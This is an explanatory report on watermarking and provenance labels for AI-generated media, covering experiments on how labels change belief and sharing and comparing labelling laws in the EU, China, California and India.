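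A text with no detectable watermark may still come from a model. It may be too short, someone may have edited it, or it may come from an older model or another company's, since a detector with Claude's key cannot recognise Gemini's watermark. Suppose the newspaper receives 1,000 accounts of the flood, of which people wrote 600, Claude wrote 200 and other models wrote 200. If the detector flags 150 of Claude's and nothing else, 850 accounts remain, and 250 of them come from AI. Each remaining account has about a 29% chance of being AI-written, compared with 40% before the check.

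Using every company's detector would find more machine-written texts, but each detector adds its own errors. If the newspaper ran 20 detectors and each wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000, it would wrongly accuse about 12 of the 600 people.

A watermark is more dependable when the writer wants to keep it. Claremont Graduate University in California plans to have students do their programming and research assignments with a model that runs on the university's own computer. A reader who works on the project explained on Aaronson's blog that the university will watermark the model's output so that students can show they used the approved model.

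## What labels do to the people who see them

Most people learn of a watermark or a Content Credential only if a platform displays a notice about it. The Dais' *Human or AI* reports that 82% of Canadian residents surveyed in 2024 wanted platforms to label synthetic media. The case for such labels assumes that people judge content better when they know where it came from. Experiments support this only in part, because labels that make people doubt false claims also make them doubt true ones.

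### How it was made, whether it misleads, who published it

People often confuse three kinds of label. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how someone made the content. A harm label, such as "manipulated" or "false", warns that the content may mislead. A source label names whoever made or published the content, and may add the date and place. A platform can produce a process label automatically from a watermark or a manifest, but a harm label requires somebody to judge the content.

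Three hard cases show why one kind cannot do the work of another.

| Case | Process label | Harm label | Source label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's flood photograph, sharpened with AI | "Edited with AI" is accurate but may suggest there was no flood | Not needed | Names Ana or her agency |
| Her unaltered photograph, with a caption naming another city | "Captured with a camera" is accurate and may make the caption more believable | Needed, but someone has to check the caption | May show the real date and place |
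| An AI illustration that a newspaper openly presents as one | "AI-generated" is accurate | Not needed | Names the newspaper |

Meta replaced its label "Made with AI" with the vaguer "AI Info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). The 18 people in the study's focus groups could not agree on which AI edits need a label. A few thought minor edits needed none, since people have used filters for years. Others wanted a label on every AI edit, because it is hard to tell when an edit has changed a picture's meaning.

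### Effects on belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared label wordings in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner under the image. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

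In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. If ratings follow a bell curve, these effects would move a typical viewer from the 50th percentile to about the 44th and 39th, respectively. In the second experiment, a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

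Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any label that caused doubt would have looked like a success. Earlier evidence had suggested that labels also cause doubt about true content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of a "False" label, according to The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*. Gilardi suggests that ratings fell because many readers assume AI wrote the whole article without human supervision.

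Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested the same problem with images. In April 2025, they showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union and asked them to judge whether each post's claim was true. Half the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group of participants saw no labels. The other two saw "AI-Generated" labels, which were sometimes wrong in one of the groups.

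| Post | Accuracy of the groups that saw labels |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Higher |
| AI image, true claim | Lower |
| Human-made image, false claim | Lower |
| Human-made image, true claim | No clear difference |

The benefit in the first row was small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the false claims when the AI image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, so the label protected about 28 viewers in every 1,000. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, averaging 0.41 on a standard measure of that ability, against 0.47 for the group without labels. The difference in scores only just reached statistical significance, and is roughly the difference between picking the true post out of a pair 61% and 63% of the time.

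The pattern suggests that participants treated the label as a hint that the claim was false instead of examining the claim more closely. This shortcut harms honest illustrators and benefits people who put false captions on real photographs.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to explain that the label shows whether AI was used to make the content, not whether the content is true, though they say researchers still need to test whether such explanations prevent the side effects. If Gilardi is right about readers' assumptions, a label that specifies what the AI did, such as "AI translated this article", should do less damage than "AI-generated". Showing viewers which area of a picture changed, as Young and colleagues recommend, should help in the same way.

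### Effects on sharing and opinion

A label can lower belief without slowing a post's spread. In Wittenberg and colleagues' two experiments, the plain AI label reduced people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, neither distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI did reduce willingness to share. People also share posts because they find them entertaining or personally relevant, and an AI label does not make a post less entertaining. Headlines may be different, since Altay and Gilardi's participants were less willing to share the labelled ones.

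Whether this is a failure depends on the label's purpose. A platform that only wants to inform viewers has no reason to discourage them from sharing a harmless AI picture, but one that wants to slow the spread of deceptive posts has to give them a harm label, remove them, or show them to fewer people.

Labels seem to have even less effect on political opinions. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They labelled the message as the work of an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no difference. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, notes that most participants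 had believed the labels, so inattention is a poor explanation for the result.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar split in a nationally representative sample of 3,861 adults in Britain, surveyed in mid-2024. Participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC news page, and half saw a notice at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and made readers less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for it.

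Labels may matter more for a picture of a flood than for an essay on flood defences, because a reader can judge the essay's argument without knowing who wrote it, but the picture is evidence of a flood only if a camera recorded it. None of these experiments compared the two directly.

In Wang and colleagues' study, the notice lowered perceived accuracy less among the half of participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The researchers had expected the opposite. This is weak evidence that the effect of labels may shrink as people get used to AI. If so, results from 2023 and 2024 would be a poor guide to the present.

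### When unlabelled pictures seem more genuine

Viewers who see labels on some AI images may conclude that images without labels are real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, after a similar finding that fact-check warnings on some headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without them.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labelling some images makes unlabelled ones more believable, using 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 mock Instagram posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with news photographs, and rated whether the event shown had really happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, an "AI-generated" label lowered the labelled image's rating by 0.091, or 0.27 standard deviations. A "Misleading" label lowered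 it by about as much, perhaps because its small print also mentioned AI. Seeing labels on some images raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations.

The spillover is only a fifth of the direct effect, but it applies to every unlabelled image. Let q be the share of AI images that a platform labels. Labelling leaves the average AI image no less believable than before if

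0.091 × q = 0.019 × (1 − q),

which gives q ≈ 17%. Below that share, labels would on balance make AI images more convincing. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images in the journalists' audit of March 2026.

That calculation is probably too pessimistic. People who see fewer labels may draw weaker conclusions from a missing one. For unlabelled AI images alone, Pawelczyk and colleagues found an increase of 0.011, which could have been due to chance. The increase was larger for genuine photographs, at 0.024, where it is a benefit because the events did happen.

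The benefit becomes a harm when a genuine photograph has a false caption. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study believed such captions more often when they saw AI labels on other posts. They may have assumed that the platform had checked everything, or been too focused on spotting AI to consider older kinds of deception. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, even though one group in that study saw labels on only half of the AI-generated headlines. The effect is therefore better supported for images than for text.

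The usual response is to label genuine material too. In the fact-checking research, adding a "Verified" label to checked stories removed the extra belief in unmarked ones, apparently because people stopped reading a missing warning as approval. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice, which relies on C2PA data, is a step in this direction. But it cannot help with a false caption, and may make one more persuasive. A source label with the date and place would be more useful to Tom, the reader abroad, because he could see that the photograph shows a different city from the one in the caption.

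### Trust in the publisher

Provenance labels can increase trust in a publisher. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed previews of news articles to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each preview had either no provenance label or one of three labels of increasing detail. Participants rated their trust in the outlet on a seven-point scale.

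| Label under the picture | Change in trust in the outlet |
|---|---|
| Content Credentials logo and provider's name | +0.13 |
| Also the source, date and place | +0.29 |
| Also how the outlet verified the picture, and its editing history | +0.50 |

Outlets with a poor reputation gained slightly more than trusted ones. Trials at the BBC gave a similar result. Research Live's *Trust in news media could be boosted by including image provenance* reports that provenance acted as an "equaliser" between types of images, and that the types people already trusted more than moderately gained little.

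Whether the extra trust was deserved is less clear. All the pictures were genuine stock or editorial photographs, so the experiment could not show whether labels help people recognise a fake. Trattner and colleagues made up any details they could not find about a picture and used standard placeholder text for the editing history, and participants had no way of knowing this. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed label is persuasive, which helps both honest newspapers and dishonest ones that fill in the same fields.

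Earlier evidence suggests that provenance can help people recognise deceptive media. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023), 595 people could see the editing histories of pictures and videos in a mock social media feed. The histories often made participants doubt deceptive items, particularly when they showed that an item combined several images. But when a history was marked "incomplete" or "invalid", participants sometimes disbelieved honest items too, because they mistook a problem with the record for a problem with the item itself.

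This confusion matters because genuine files do fail validation, as the Arizona election office's picture did after a year. Young and colleagues propose showing the public only high-confidence results, so viewers would not see a failure warning on such pictures. A platform that adopted this rule would still need to warn viewers about revoked certificates. Otherwise, forgeries like those from the Nikon camera would lose their credential without anyone learning why.

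Publishers who disclose that they use AI tend to lose trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people who disclosed using AI lost trust even if participants already suspected it. This gives publishers a reason not to disclose AI use when disclosure is voluntary and detection is unlikely.

Explaining why AI was used may reduce the loss of trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Lu on AI-generated news images. Readers responded better when the news organisation explained that it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it cited costs or gave only a disclaimer. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used a photograph.

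### The liar's dividend

It is also easier to deny the truth when people know that convincing fakes exist. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". An official in a genuine recording can plausibly claim that AI made it, because AI can make recordings like it.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real political scandal, then saw an invented response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked on supporters of both parties when the scandal was reported in writing, but it had little effect when participants saw video. A fact-check could also cancel the gain in support.

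The result for video may not last. Participants probably believed the videos because they thought video was hard to fake, and synthetic video has since become cheap and convincing. The experiments found no fall in general trust in the media, and Wang and colleagues' label did not increase general concern about misinformation. A single denial or label does not seem to make people more cynical in general, though seeing them repeatedly over years might.

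A recent case from Sudan shows how people respond outside a survey. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses reactions to a tweet in which a man named Ardol dismissed a recording as AI-generated. Most commenters who discussed the claim rejected it because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not imitate. But replies to the tweet showed less trust and more uncertainty than replies to a tweet with an actual deepfake. A denial can therefore create confusion even when most people reject it. The commenters' reasoning will become less reliable as AI gets better at imitating slang.

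A denial can help a defendant in court even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the voice. Even if the judges reject the claim, the prosecution may have to spend time and money answering it.

Signing genuine recordings is the obvious reply, but it moves part of the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a probability:

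deniability = 1 − chance that the recording is genuine.

The book puts the dividend at zero for a signed recording once most genuine recordings are signed, assuming that nobody can forge the signature. But the dividend rises for an unsigned recording as signing becomes common, just as a missing credential would make a flood picture more suspicious. The book calls this a price on not signing. It would fall on honest witnesses whose recordings have no credential, while the official who denies the flood would benefit.

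### Do people notice or understand the details?

Viewers often overlook labels. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study admitted that they had missed the banner at first, even though they saw only one post. Many people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' focus groups had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. Few of them knew that files could carry provenance metadata, and some were surprised at how easily anyone can delete it.

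People are also poor judges of whether a label is correct. In one group in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, every label was correct and every AI image had one, yet 67% of the group thought they had seen unlabelled AI images and 49% thought they had seen human-made images with an AI label. The questions may have prompted some of these answers, but the results still suggest that platforms cannot rely on users to report labelling mistakes, and that users may lose trust in a system that works.

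How often people open a detailed provenance record is harder to establish. Trattner and colleagues showed the details already open beneath the picture, but on a real news site a reader may see only the small logo and have to click on it for the rest. In that case, the result for the logo alone, a gain of 0.13 points overall and none in the United States, is a better guide to what most readers would experience.

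Designers could make labels harder to miss. Wittenberg and colleagues mention screens that hide an image until the viewer clicks through a warning, though these have drawbacks. Such a screen might suit a fabricated disaster picture but would be too much for a cartoon of a cat. Young and colleagues want C2PA to press for consistent displays based on research, including tools that show provenance in the feed. Trattner and colleagues' participants responded best to the fullest details, while the focus groups asked for simple rules and labels. A short notice that opens into a fuller record would accommodate both preferences, but only people who click would see the details.

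### From surveys to daily use

Survey experiments probably make labels look more effective than they are in daily use. Participants know they will have to answer questions about a post, whereas people scrolling through a feed typically give each post a few seconds. Participants also report what they would share, which may differ from what they actually share. Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, so they cannot show whether people stop noticing a label after seeing it many times. Earlier research on warnings suggests that the effect weakens with repetition.

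The samples limit the conclusions too. Most participants lived in the United States or Europe, and many belonged to online panels of people who take surveys for money. Nearly all the experiments took place before mid-2025, when synthetic images were less common than they are now. Viewers who expect AI images everywhere might ignore an "AI-generated" label, or rely on it more because they no longer trust themselves to spot fakes.

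Platforms could answer many of these questions by showing a label to a random half of their users and comparing what the two halves share, report and click on. They already record most of this behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* calls on AI developers and platforms to publish more about the effects of their labels. Outside researchers would also need to know which posts the platform had failed to label, since the effect of labelling on unlabelled pictures depends on those posts.

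## What the law now requires

Until recently, companies could choose whether to mark AI output and whether to show people a label. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act removed much of that choice when it began to apply on 2 August 2026.

The Act distinguishes providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. The company behind an image generator is a provider and must put a machine-readable mark in its output. A weather website that publishes a picture from that generator is a deployer and may have to add a visible label. Article 50 also covers chatbots and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain whom the article covers, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the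 article means. Companies had to comply before the guidelines were in force. On 20 July the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their formal adoption until every translation was finished.

### The maker of the AI system

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires makers of AI systems to ensure that software can detect the images, sound, video and text their systems produce as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, with instructions for meeting these requirements.

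The experts concluded that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for material that people can share online. Signatories therefore use two. They record in the file's metadata that AI generated or altered the content, then sign and timestamp that record. They also embed an imperceptible watermark, which should survive if the metadata is lost. Young and colleagues recommended the same combination in their Microsoft study. The code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description. Signatories can leave out the AI system, its maker and the edits it performed, so the record can be very brief.

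Plain text needs only a watermark because it has no place for metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs no mark. A PDF or web page can hold metadata, so it needs both metadata and a watermark. One mark is also enough for a product that mainly instructs its user, if its output cannot leave the device. Fingerprints and logs of past output are optional and cannot replace the marks.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists computer source code, messages that only machines read, and intermediate material in film production as outside the duty. Tools that help with standard editing are also exempt. Sharpening Ana's flood photograph would presumably be exempt, but erasing an object from it with AI probably would not, since the code of practice gives object removal as an example of manipulation worth recording.

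The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, giving some generators a short transition period before they had to mark their output. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a generator on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, while one launched in September had to mark its output from the first day. Publishers had no transition period for labelling.

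Signatories must also try to keep the metadata of any file a user feeds into their system. For example, an AI editor should keep the Content Credential of any picture a user opens in it. Signatories must forbid users to remove metadata marks, and may not sell tools for defeating them.

### Free detectors and the February 2027 deadline

A mark is of little use to Tom, the reader abroad, if he can't check for it, so signatories have to offer a free detector. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes a late concession to small companies, which lets a service with fewer than a million monthly users charge people who submit very large numbers of files if its detector is expensive to run. Journalists, researchers, regulators and civil society groups never pay.

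A company must open its detector to the public if the public may see the content. Plain text is again an exception. Because text watermarks are less dependable, a company may limit its text detector to verified experts until the technology improves. Anthropic's restricted preview is therefore compatible with the code, even though Tom cannot use it.

The European Commission's code also addresses several faults in existing checking tools. The result must show, as far as feasible, whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. The operator must delete the uploaded file immediately after the check. On request, the operator must supply a signed result containing the file's hash and the time, so Nora could later prove which picture she had checked and what the detector reported.

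For now, someone with a picture of unknown origin may have to try every company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can support a common way to query one another's detectors, run a shared detector, add a "signpost" (a publicly readable mark that identifies the right detector to use), or propose an equally good alternative.

These choices would affect errors as well as convenience, because each extra detector adds its own false positives. If signposts were used, a tool would find none in Ana's genuine photograph and would not need to run any detector. But a forger who removes a signpost may prevent the tool from finding a watermark that is still there.

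The code sets no minimum detection rate. Companies have to test their marks against compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attack, and regulators can ask for the results. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own, so a company could meet these requirements with a rather weak watermark.

### The person who publishes the content

A publisher must label deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or manipulated image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly have existed. The synthetic flood picture easily qualifies because it shows a real street and could be mistaken for a photograph.

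Broadcasters objected to the draft of this definition. The EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) warned that it would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media. ACT's *Joint Letter to EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026) argued that this would make labels less informative. The experiments on labels partly support the broadcasters, since an AI label also makes people doubt true claims. The Commission's final interpretation lets publishers consider what their audience expects, so ordinary special effects in a film are unlikely to need a deepfake label.

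The label must contain the letters "AI" and be visible at first sight, without a click. The Commission offers free icons. Two of them add the word "generated" or "modified", because people in user tests noticed and understood those versions better. A video needs the label at the start and again after interruptions such as advertisements, and a sound recording needs a spoken notice or a recognisable tone. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical can put the notice somewhere less intrusive, such as the opening credits.

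AI-written text needs a label only if somebody publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. Even then, the publisher can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission requires the reviewer to examine the substance, so correcting the spelling is not enough.

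If the newspaper has Claude draft a report on the flood and Nora's counterpart there checks the facts, the report can appear without a label. The text may still carry a watermark, so a detector could correctly identify it as machine-written even though the law doesn't require the newspaper to disclose this. The exemption does not cover pictures, so an AI-generated deepfake beside the report needs a label no matter how carefully an editor has examined it.

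This exemption is hard to police because an authority can confirm that a review procedure exists much more easily than it can find out whether anyone followed it. Established media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories have to name the responsible person and describe how they organise reviews, but nobody has to record that a particular article was reviewed.

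A larger gap is that Article 50 does not require private individuals to label deepfakes they make and spread on social media in a personal capacity, because they are not deployers. The duty applies if they regularly earn money from the activity or otherwise act professionally. Other laws, such as those on fraud or defamation, may still apply.

### Platforms and camera makers

A social network that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer either. The European Commission "strongly" encourages such companies to preserve marks, but Article 50 does not require it. The article therefore still allows a network to remove a picture's Content Credential during an ordinary upload, which is the most common way for credentials to be lost. A network that offers its own image generator has a provider's duties for that generator's output. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, also requires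 the largest platforms to reduce risks to society.

Article 50 places no duty on the maker of Ana's camera as long as the camera only records what is in front of it. The maker would become a provider if it added a feature that generates or substantially alters pictures. The European rules therefore require companies to mark synthetic material but leave the certification of genuine photographs to the market.

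### Signatories, absentees and fines

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the part for makers of AI systems and 219 signed the part for publishers, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the first part. Lufthansa, Getty Images, the National Bank of Romania, many advertising agencies and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites signed the second.

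Apple, Amazon, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok were on neither list. Adobe's absence is striking, since it started the Content Authenticity Initiative, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. Companies that did not sign are not necessarily breaking the law, but they face more work because the European Commission expects them to prove that their own methods are adequate, and authorities in different countries will assess those methods individually.

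The Commission advertises the code as a way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance", but under the code's own text, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Some companies signed with reservations. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presented the decision as a continuation of Google's work on C2PA and SynthID, while PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code* (2026) described the same statement as openly critical of the rules in places.

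Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms the Act uses the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million could pay at most €150,000. National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office oversees systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as Anthropic's Claude, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines.

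### China, California and India

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. A service that generates content must identify itself in a hidden mark in the file's metadata. It must also add a visible label where the content could confuse or mislead the public. The measures require much more of platforms than European law does. A platform must check each upload for the hidden mark and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares the content to be synthetic, the platform must describe it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of generation, it must describe the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

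California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers image, video and sound generators with more than a million monthly users, but not text generators. AB 853, an amendment signed in October 2025, delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly strip it, as far as technically feasible. Websites that host downloadable AI systems may not knowingly offer any that don't add the required marks. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users include a record of origin in what they capture, and must switch this on by default. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

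India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that create realistic synthetic pictures, video or sound must label them prominently and add a permanent identifier where feasible. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it is synthetic. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that the label cover a tenth of the picture. The amendment also cut the time for obeying an official removal order from 36 hours to three.

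| Who | European Union | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the AI system | Hidden marks and a detector | Hidden mark, often a visible label too | Hidden mark, free detector, visible label as an option | Visible label and hidden identifier |
| Person who publishes | Labels deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text, if acting professionally | Declares AI content when posting | No duty under this law | Declares AI content on large networks |
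| Platform | No duty under Article 50 | Looks for marks and labels posts | Keeps and shows provenance data from 2027 | Large networks check declarations and label posts |
| Camera maker | No duty | No duty | Offers a record of origin from 2028 | No duty |

### The flood picture under three laws

Suppose an image generator with five million monthly users launches worldwide in September 2026. In December, a commercial weather website uses it to make the synthetic flood picture, publishes the picture beside a report, and posts it on a large social network.

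In Europe, the generator's maker signs a record of the picture's AI origin, embeds a watermark and provides a free detector. The weather site puts an "AI generated" icon on the picture. When the network shrinks the file, it removes the signed record, which doesn't breach Article 50. The icon stays if the site placed it in the pixels, and the watermark probably survives too. If a teenager had made the picture as a joke, the maker would still have had to include the signed record and watermark, but nobody would have had to add the icon.

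California requires the generator to add a hidden record containing its maker's name, the system's version, the time and an identification number. The generator must also offer the weather site a visible label, which the site can decline. The network can still discard the hidden record in December, but from January it must keep the record where feasible and let users inspect it.

Under the Chinese rules, the generator writes a visible notice on the picture. The standard requires the characters to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, or 40 pixels on a 1,200-by-800-pixel picture. The site can request a copy without the notice if it accepts responsibility for labelling, and the generator's maker must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. Either way, the site must declare the picture as synthetic when posting it, and the teenager would have to do the same.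 The network reads the metadata and adds its own notice.

The Chinese rules give a viewer the best chance of seeing a warning, because three parties have to act and each can make up for another's failure. They also produce the most complete record linking a picture to the person who asked for it. Someone who makes satirical pictures of officials would probably object to that record, though a weather site may not.

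### The first signs of compliance

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 so far, but it is too early to conclude much from that, because the marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December.

Some companies have changed their practices because of the law. Anthropic, for example, began watermarking Claude's text. OpenAI, which had shelved its own text watermark, has signed the code. But signing is only a promise, and outsiders cannot easily check text watermarks while access to the detectors is restricted.

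The best independent measurements come from Indicator's audit of platform labels in March 2026, before the duty applied. Repeating the audit would be useful but would not directly measure compliance with Article 50, because a platform could ignore the marks even if a generator had marked every picture correctly.

### Can compulsion replace goodwill?

The case for mandates follows from the failures of earlier voluntary schemes, in which signers did the work and others got the benefit. Marking AI output has the same problem, but if every large company has to do it, none loses much by complying.

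A fine gives companies a reason to comply only if they think it is likely enough. Suppose the company with a turnover of €10 billion thinks that marking would cost it €15 million in lost business. Its maximum fine is €300 million, so complying is cheaper once the chance of that fine exceeds 5%. Enforcement also mattered for Debian, whose signatures lasted because its servers check for them. China's platform checks are the closest legal equivalent, while Europe relies on regulators, who will examine far fewer files.

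Legal requirements probably solve the adoption problem for large AI companies. They do less to help people prove that real media is genuine, because only California's camera rule would help Ana do that for her photograph.

Compliance is a heavier burden for small firms. They need a marking system, a detector, test results and a plan for retiring the detector, since any replacement must still recognise old marks. The European Commission's code lets them use another company's marks, detector and test results, which should remove most of the engineering work for a start-up that builds on a large company's model. About half of the organisations that had signed the code by July were small, recently founded companies. This suggests that many such firms can manage the burden, though those that could not would not have signed.

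Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, are a more serious difficulty. An open licence does not exempt a system from Article 50, and Black Forest Labs and Mistral, which publish open-weight models, have signed the code. But anyone who runs a model on their own machine can delete the step that adds the watermark. The signature is also weaker there, because the user could copy the signing key, and the code relaxes its requirement to protect the key for that reason.

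If 950 of 1,000 synthetic pictures of the flood came from ordinary services and 50 came from propagandists using a modified open model, the law could get 95% of the pictures marked and still miss the 50 that mattered most. Viewers might trust those 50 a little more because they lacked a label. California's ban on hosting unmarked systems will make them harder to find, but it will not remove copies that people already have. The mandate is more useful against careless deceivers, who use whatever tool is on their phone and do not think to remove the mark.

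Lawmakers have also required marks that the technology cannot yet deliver reliably. IPTC states that no current method meets all four of the Act's requirements. The code requires tamper-evident timestamps, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that C2PA's can be replaced. It also requires watermarks in text of just over 200 tokens, although a strict detector would miss most marked passages of that length if the wording could vary little.

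The phrase "technically feasible" protects companies from punishment for such failures, and the European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years. Article 50 regulates the people who make and publish synthetic media, but not how others interpret the marks. It therefore does not protect a student whose teacher treats a positive result as proof of cheating, or a photographer whose editor trusts somebody else's picture because it has no mark.
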